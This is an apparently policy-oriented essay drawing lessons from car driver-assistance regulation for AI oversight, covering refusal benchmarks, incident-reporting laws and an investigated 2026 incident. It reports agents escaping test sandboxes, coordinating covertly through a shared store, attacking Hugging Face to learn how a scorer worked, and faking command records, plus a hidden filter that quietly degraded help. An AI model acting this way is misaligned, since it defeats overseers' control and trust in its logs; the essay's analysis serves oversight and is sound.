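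A much less open filter in Fable 5 was meant to recognise requests to help develop advanced language models and give less effective help without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical document, but users would not have known when it was happening to them. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company made the filter visible and apologised after an outcry. The company explained that it had hidden the filter because people can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false positives.

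That explanation points to the main difference from driving, which is that some people will try to get past the filter. Someone who wants a weapon will use whatever a company publishes about its filter, whereas Ford had little to lose by publishing its rule because a broken-down car can't adapt to evade the detector. This is a good reason to keep the filter's exact boundary secret, but it doesn't justify hiding from users that they are getting worse answers. Hiding that could mislead a researcher as badly as an undisclosed braking rule misleads a driver.

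Choosing what to disclose takes some care. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models identical biology research prompts, and the models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. It would be tempting to rank the models' safety by that rate. But a model that refuses everything does not distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones any better than a model that refuses nothing. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which is

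*J* = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

Both of those useless models would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', with no improvement in spotting the riskier prompts. The measure is also limited because a simple count of refusals can't capture cases where a model hedged and then helped, which half of the 18 leading models sometimes did.

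A company that can't find an acceptable threshold can also hold the product back. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Ford chose a milder restriction, a lower top speed for hands-free driving.

### Test in the conditions of use

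The Mach-E scored well in tests at up to 50 mph and then hit stopped cars at over 70. Evaluations of AI models often leave out the person who will use the model, which is as important a gap as the missing higher speeds in the Mach-E's tests.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so anyone who saw only that result would have expected a large benefit from giving doctors the model.

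Later trials went better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, doctors using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the other, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians worked with an AI that gave either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources, though the teams still did not clearly beat the AI alone. The benefit seems to depend on the model and on how people work with it, so testing the model by itself can't measure the benefit.

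Test questions can also be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. Chanda and colleagues compared language models with and without a search for medical sources, but only on the 45.5% of questions for which the search system rated the evidence it found as sufficient, so the test left out the less favorable cases. On those questions, drawn from public collections, searching improved the Llama 4 model's accuracy by 1.4 points. On questions written from case reports published after the model's training, the gain was 10.9 points. The question formats differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the older test probably understated what the system could do.

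Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. They found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about copying, but the trial didn't measure whether the doctors would have caught a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

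Field data need the same scrutiny as crash reports. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This agrees with the experiment on paid testers. But the sample contains only flagged sessions, so these percentages aren't rates of harm across all sessions, and people who choose different modes may do different work.

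AI developers have a large advantage over carmakers because they can safely stage the dangerous event in real use. A software company can show a user a fake dangerous command and make sure that approving it does nothing, as Anthropic did. It could run the same test with consenting customers during their everyday work, where the results would be more informative. AI developers therefore have much less excuse than carmakers for not knowing how often users catch the dangerous event.

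### Systems with no fixed road

All five lessons assume that someone can say what the system is for. Ford could list the highways and speeds for BlueCruise, but users may ask the same language model to answer a tax question, interpret a chest X-ray report and rewrite a database. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* draws this contrast in medicine, where developers validate a diagnostic tool for one narrow use, while a general-purpose language model may be more reliable in some clinical settings than in others.

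This is a serious objection to the lesson about testing. No test programme can cover everything people will ask, and a good result in dermatology is weak evidence about surgery. The objection weakens the lessons about limits and safety layers less, because a developer can apply those to specific actions, such as deleting a production database, that are dangerous whatever the task. A hospital or bank that builds a product on a general model can also define a narrow use for it and test that. Some harm will get past both approaches, such as bad advice that a person acts on, or a series of steps that each look harmless.

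A language model's errors can also be harder to notice than a missed obstacle. A driver who looks up and recognises a stopped car knows that the cruise control has failed, but a wrong diagnosis from a language model can read exactly like a right one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make such advice more credible, and that an agent's mistake can become embedded in the steps that follow. The first claim is plausible but not well tested. *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had directly examined whether fluent language increases overreliance, though Chanda and colleagues' result on supportive-looking citations may come closest.

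If the objection is right, supervising language models will be harder than the driving experiments suggest, since the Volvo drivers had the obstacle in plain view. This difficulty is partly offset because a programmer can run the code and a doctor can order another test, while a driver has only the view through the windshield. Human checks are probably most useful when they use evidence like this, which doesn't come from the model. Rereading the model's explanation or the sources it cited is a much weaker safeguard.

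## Reporting and investigation lessons for AI oversight

People who supervise AI systems miss many errors, so regulators need to learn which failures were missed and why. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents.

The record of driver-assistance crashes suggests where AI incident-reporting laws will fall short. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, counts of reports are misleading without usage figures, and a report without logs rarely shows what went wrong. A more basic problem is that the AI laws cover very few incidents.

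### What developers must report

The table compares the AI laws with NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) for cars with partial automation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary 2025 code of practice supplies the deadlines.

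| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Must logs be kept? | Is usage reported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGO (cars) | A crash with a Level 2 system on in the last 30 seconds, and a death, hospital trip, airbag deployment or collision with someone outside a car | 5 days from notice | NHTSA | Individual reports, with three items open to redaction | Cars need not record automation data | No |
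| California, SB 53 | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | Incident documentation for five years, under the code | No |

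California's reporting rules appear on Counsel Stack, a legal database, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both states also give a developer 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A "critical safety incident" is much rarer than the name suggests. The first of the four kinds is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke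 this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

By comparison, a carmaker has to report a crash in which nobody was hurt if an airbag deployed.

The deadlines are also looser than they look. Under the SGO, a carmaker's deadline runs from when it receives a customer's complaint, even an unverified one, but New York's 72 hours begin only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe so. A developer that takes three weeks to reach that point still meets the deadline if it files within the next 72 hours, whereas a carmaker would have had to report within five days of the first complaint.

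The state reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may add what it learns later but does not have to. New York's office can make rules requiring more, including information after an incident, without a new law.

### The attack that California's law did not cover

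In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents got out of their isolated environments and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

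Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, so this incident could only qualify as the fourth, and it would have to meet every part of that definition. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception. But Arnold and Llerena consider the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the attack did little damage and injured nobody.

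That last requirement may be easier to meet than they suggest. The statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents arguably did both, though the damage was far below a billion dollars. But when a law depends on this kind of argument, a company can easily justify not filing.

Arnold and Llerena's better objection is that these laws require someone to decide whether a model deceived its developer before the state is entitled to a report, when that is often clear only after an investigation. They would instead require reports of events that reveal something new about risk, such as an unexpected hacking ability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt.

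The EU code comes closer to covering the attack because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models involved was an internal research model. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

OpenAI has since asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state published recommendations, including wider incident reporting, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

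### Detection, usage and logs

A lower threshold would not help with incidents that developers fail to notice. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash only through outsiders. The public first heard of the July attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. These dates show the value of hearing from people outside the company, although they do not establish when OpenAI first knew.

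California partly provides for this. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The Philadelphia case suggests that reports from outsiders deserve at least as much attention, since they can reveal incidents the developer has missed.

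None of the four rules requires usage figures, so AI incident reports, like the SGO's crash reports, will not be enough to calculate incident rates. California's summary will also be anonymised, so outsiders could not use it to calculate a developer's rate even if the developer published its own usage. Developers would need to count their own agents' sessions as well as customer traffic, because events like the July attack can happen in internal testing.

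The first of these summaries is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, that will be very weak evidence of safety, because the state has already decided that the July attack didn't count as an incident.

The third gap is in log retention. The only records New York requires a company to keep are the passages it redacts from documents it publishes. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and delete the agents' transcripts the next week without breaking the RAISE Act's reporting rules. The San Antonio inquiry found a similar gap in carmakers' crash records. The EU code requires much more, including a root-cause analysis of the incident, but it binds only companies that have signed it.

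### METR's six days at OpenAI

The July attack did get an outside inquiry, because OpenAI agreed to one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

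The table compares this inquiry with the NTSB's investigation of the two Ford crashes.

| | NTSB, Ford crashes | METR, Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Set by the NTSB | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which chose the dates |
| Main evidence | The cars' recorders, read with Ford's help | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages, supplied by OpenAI |
| Control of the text | The NTSB's board | METR, but OpenAI could remove anything not already public |
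| Time from event to report | About 25 months | About six weeks |
| Safeguards and remedies | Covered, with recommendations | Out of scope |

METR found that about 1,200 agents used a shared software store as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The inquiry also changed the explanation for the break-in. Early accounts, such as one in The Decoder, said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to generate the "flags", the pieces of data that prove a successful break-in. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked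 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

Two ordinary faults made this behaviour more likely. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, so agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The software store did not separate its users, so agents could find each other through it. A reader told only that "agents hacked a company to steal test answers" would have concluded that the answers needed better protection, which would have fixed neither fault.

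METR's evidence had gaps, but it found an unusually good way to measure them. On the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped the first. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Before the third visit, the investigators had mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage of the agents' project.

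The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, METR found faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents also had administrator access to the computers that held the message board by July 19, before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but cannot rule it out. Crash investigators rarely have to consider whether a car forged its own record, but investigators of AI agents do, so developers need to store logs where agents cannot change them.

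METR had so much material that it had to rely on AI for most of the reading. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using a different developer's model as a second reader would be a sensible precaution, though that model might make some of the same mistakes.

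METR could not examine how training had produced this behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after July 13, but both were outside the scope of METR's investigation. METR also could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The best argument for compulsory inquiries is in one of METR's footnotes. In it, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI deserves credit for sharing so much. But an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

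### An investigator separate from the regulator

The NTSB has that kind of independence. It can criticize the regulator for doing too little, as it criticized NHTSA after the Mountain View crash. An AI regulator that had accepted a developer's safety plan would find it awkward to report that the plan was bad. Regulators also tend to look for a violation or a defect, while an investigator can name causes that broke no rule, such as an impossible test question.

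Current proposals are incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Arnold and Llerena want public authorities to have investigative powers and outside auditors to help gather the facts. California's recommendations would impose stronger controls through mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. But the governor's summary of them mentions no separate body that would investigate incidents and publish the causes.

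METR's proposal would be the quickest to adopt because it needs no legislation, but companies could decide whom to admit and what to show them. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would solve the access problem, though it would work less well if the investigating authority had also set the safety rules that failed. An AI incident board on the NTSB's model would need a right to the evidence, freedom to choose its cases and control over its own reports.

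An AI investigator modeled on the NTSB would also share its main weakness, which is that regulators can leave its recommendations unmet. The NTSB's requests for better crash data went largely unmet for nine years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. NHTSA and the Department of Transportation did reply to the recommendations, so requiring a reply is evidently not enough. A stronger rule would require the regulator to adopt each recommendation by a fixed date or publish its reasons for refusing, which a court or legislature could then examine.

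Making the board's recommendations binding would be riskier. Companies have some reason to cooperate with the NTSB because nobody can use its reports against them in damages suits. If a board could order expensive changes, companies would be more likely to treat it as an opponent. A reasonable compromise would be to let the board issue binding orders only about evidence, such as an order to preserve a model and its logs, and leave remedies to the regulator.

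### Checking that a fix works

More than two years after opening its query into Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA had not announced whether the software update worked. AI developers also fix faults with software, by retraining a model, adding a filter or changing what an agent can access. None of the state reporting rules requires anyone to test whether such fixes work.

OpenAI investigated why its safeguards had failed and how to prevent another attack. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes. Outside review is worthwhile, but advisers a company pays are a weaker check than reviewers it cannot replace.

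AI fixes should be easier to test than car recalls. NHTSA can't repeat a crash, but a developer can rerun the same task as often as it likes, with and without the fix. If a fault appears in one run in 1,000, a checker needs about 3,000 runs without the fault to be 95% confident that it has become rarer, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The developer has to keep the old model to run the task without the fix. OpenAI says it encrypted the internal model after the attack, so it could presumably let an inspector run it in a secure setting.

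The July attack would be much more expensive to repeat, because a checker would have to rerun the whole group of agents several times. The attack developed from agents finding each other among tens of thousands running at once, so 3,000 separate runs with one agent each could all pass without incident and still not reveal the danger. The agents also spent days working out how OpenAI would score them, and in a replay they might behave well only because they recognised it as a test.

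Reporting and investigation are urgent because deployed systems keep changing. Both Fords in the fatal crashes ran BlueCruise 1.0, and version 1.4 was on sale by the end of 2026. Anthropic relaxed the biology filter on Fable 5 about two months after releasing the model. If an inquiry into an AI model took 18 months, which is NHTSA's target for an engineering analysis, its findings would probably concern a model that few people still used.

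One answer is to hold the developer responsible for the same fault in later versions. After a serious incident, the developer would turn the incident into a standard test and run it on each new model before wide use, and an outside body would check the results. Programmers already do this kind of testing for ordinary bugs and call it regression testing.

California recently passed two laws that may soon provide people who could retest AI models after an incident. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, neither law requires such a retest, but a later rule could assign that work to these organisations.

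### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Crashes are much easier to count than AI incidents. A crash happens at a particular time and place, and usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report. A patient who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out it was wrong, and the developer may not either. Even a perfect reporting law would miss most harms like these, so regulators would have to look for them by sampling conversations or surveying users.

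The boundaries of an AI incident are also hard to define. The July attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that joined in. OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which left out the message boards in May and the later compromise of its own systems. NHTSA avoids this problem by setting the 30-second window itself. An AI regulator could likewise require a report to cover everything the same models did through the same weakness, whatever dates the company would choose.

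The usual objection to broader reporting, that it would flood the government with trivial cases, has some merit. METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. If a developer ran a million agent sessions a day, and the agent tried to cheat or get around a restriction in one of every 10,000, a rule covering every attempt would produce 100 reports a day. In 25 days, the developer would have filed more reports than Tesla did under the SGO in four and a half years.

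Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the reporting burden, such as letting companies combine minor events in periodic reports. In urgent cases, a company could send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem. This seems right, provided the periodic reports include usage figures. Regulators would still need some detail about minor events, because a few similar reports can reveal a pattern, as in NHTSA's Comma case.

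Reporting rules could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since companies that find more have more to report. Tesla's high count of crash reports, for example, partly reflects better detection. California and New York both require large developers to send regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a company that assesses less has less to disclose. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for these assessments.

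In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but say California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On that view, excluding the July attack is a serious flaw even for people who want light regulation.

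Confidentiality is a more serious concern for AI than for cars. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, while a report on why a Ford failed to detect a Honda endangers nobody. But these laws also protect commercial secrets. CalMatters (2025) reported that companies may redact what they consider trade secrets even from the incident reports that California shares with legislators and the governor. The officials responsible for safety should get the full account, and the public should get a version that leaves out the instructions for an attack.

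Fuller reports would also create risks. Customer transcripts can contain medical records or passwords, so a duty to keep all logs for years would put private information at risk to preserve evidence that investigators would seldom need. It would be safer to keep most logs briefly and preserve them for longer only after an incident. A state office that collected detailed accounts of how agents had broken out of their test environments would also attract hackers, so it would need much better security than an office that receives a date and a short statement.
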